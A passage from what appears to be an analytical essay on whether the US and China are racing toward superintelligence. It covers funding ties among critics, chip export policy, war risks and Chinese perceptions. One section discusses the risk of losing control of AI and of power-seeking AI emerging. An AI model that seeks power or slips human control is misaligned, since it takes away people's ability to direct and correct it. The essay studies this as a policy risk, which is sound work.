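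The critics have interests and connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, which published Lu's article, so the article and the paper count as one source. Open Philanthropy funds Transformer and two of the research centres that appear to have influenced Biden's policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. If the same foundation has paid for people on both sides, its funding is a poor guide to which side is right. Rendall and colleagues rely on both of Ó hÉigeartaigh's papers, so their agreement with him adds less support than it seems to.

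Lu reports a detail about China that slightly weakens the critics' case, to the extent that the case relied on the government's silence about AGI. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Lu reads this as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The wording is mild, and the Chinese phrase is ambiguous.

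Lu also compares investments. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This is good evidence that Chinese companies have not matched the American effort, but weaker evidence about whether they are trying to, since they may have raised all they could.

### Should America race anyway?

In October Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers of a race to superintelligence, including that America might lose and that the race might lead to war. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so each side may overrate its own strength, or enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack has already damaged its forces. A government might also strike first if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues have some doubt about this last possibility, because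 data centres look harmless and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that America risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a crisis.

The danger they stress most is losing control of the technology. They argue that AGI is quicker and easier to build without worrying about safety, so a race favours the careless. A race also leaves less time for safety research, takes money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. Nobody feared that the extra Minutemen Kennedy built, which may have been unnecessary, would develop aims of their own, so the missile race offers no real parallel.

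Several prominent believers in the race share this worry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt and Wang, writing with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, warned that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

Aschenbrenner gives the strongest reply to Rendall and colleagues, because he accepts the danger and draws the opposite conclusion. He wants America to build a big lead so that it can use part of it to make AI safe and then negotiate from strength. They answer that his plan assumes China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that America could then intimidate or disarm China without intolerable losses. It also assumes Washington would use its lead for safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence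 could help a would-be dictator inside America as well as one abroad.

These are serious objections to racing, but they do not show that America should slow down alone. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everybody, in which case America would gain little from being careful while a less careful rival carried on. Much therefore depends on their judgement that China is not yet racing. If they are right, America could slow down without losing much. Otherwise, they would have to argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence is so dangerous that it hardly matters which country builds it first.

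They prefer measures that need less trust. They would like the two countries to do safety research together, so that whoever builds superintelligence first has the best chance of controlling it, and they are interested in developing AI that favours defenders over attackers. They are less hopeful about a worldwide moratorium, because states might not accept the monitoring it needs and better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware.

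Other scholars doubt that there is as much to win or fear. James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, the first country to build superintelligence would not gain the decisive advantage that makes a race seem necessary, and its rival would have less reason to strike. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology and war, goes further, arguing that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge one possible reason, which is that a machine might assess a crisis more calmly than a frightened leader would.

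### How American policy looks from Beijing

Chinese officials see the United States as trying to hold their country down. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said in Washington on 1 December that America was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and that he thought the Chinese understood this. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that he insisted in the same discussion on a "favorable balance of power" in the region.

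Beijing has evidence for its suspicion. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by announcing a race for global dominance, and the new limits on remote access to chips came days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But a government that only wanted to keep a military lead would also have restricted chips. The licensed sale of Nvidia's H200s is better evidence of Washington's motive, because a government trying to strangle Chinese AI would hardly allow it. An official in Beijing could reply that Washington sells the chips to keep China dependent, as Lutnick had more or less admitted of the H20. By that reasoning, neither refusing to sell chips nor selling them could count in America's favour. The US Air Force had been just as hard to reassure in 1959, when it took a pause in Soviet missile tests as a sign that the missile was ready.

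In November, administration officials still disagreed about what Chinese factories could do. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, but he thought those efforts were probably many years behind. Trump said the same day that if America did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials understood that divisions inside the US administration were driving the latest curbs, and saw Trump as their best hope of limiting them. If she is right, they avoided the common mistake of seeing a rival as more united than it is. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes how Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport. Even so, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate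 against the new rule.

American talk of a race has also affected the argument inside China. Samm Sacks, a critic of the race narrative, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Sacks reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one secondhand remark, but it describes one way a security dilemma could work in AI. The American document could make Chinese advocates of caution look naive to their colleagues, even if it didn't frighten Xi himself.

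China has meanwhile begun to restrict exports of its own technology. At the end of November it announced controls on some robots and their parts and software, to start on 29 December, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The article cites a Reuters report that limits on selected AI products would follow. It also lists AI regulation among the subjects for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for 14 and 15 December in Miami.
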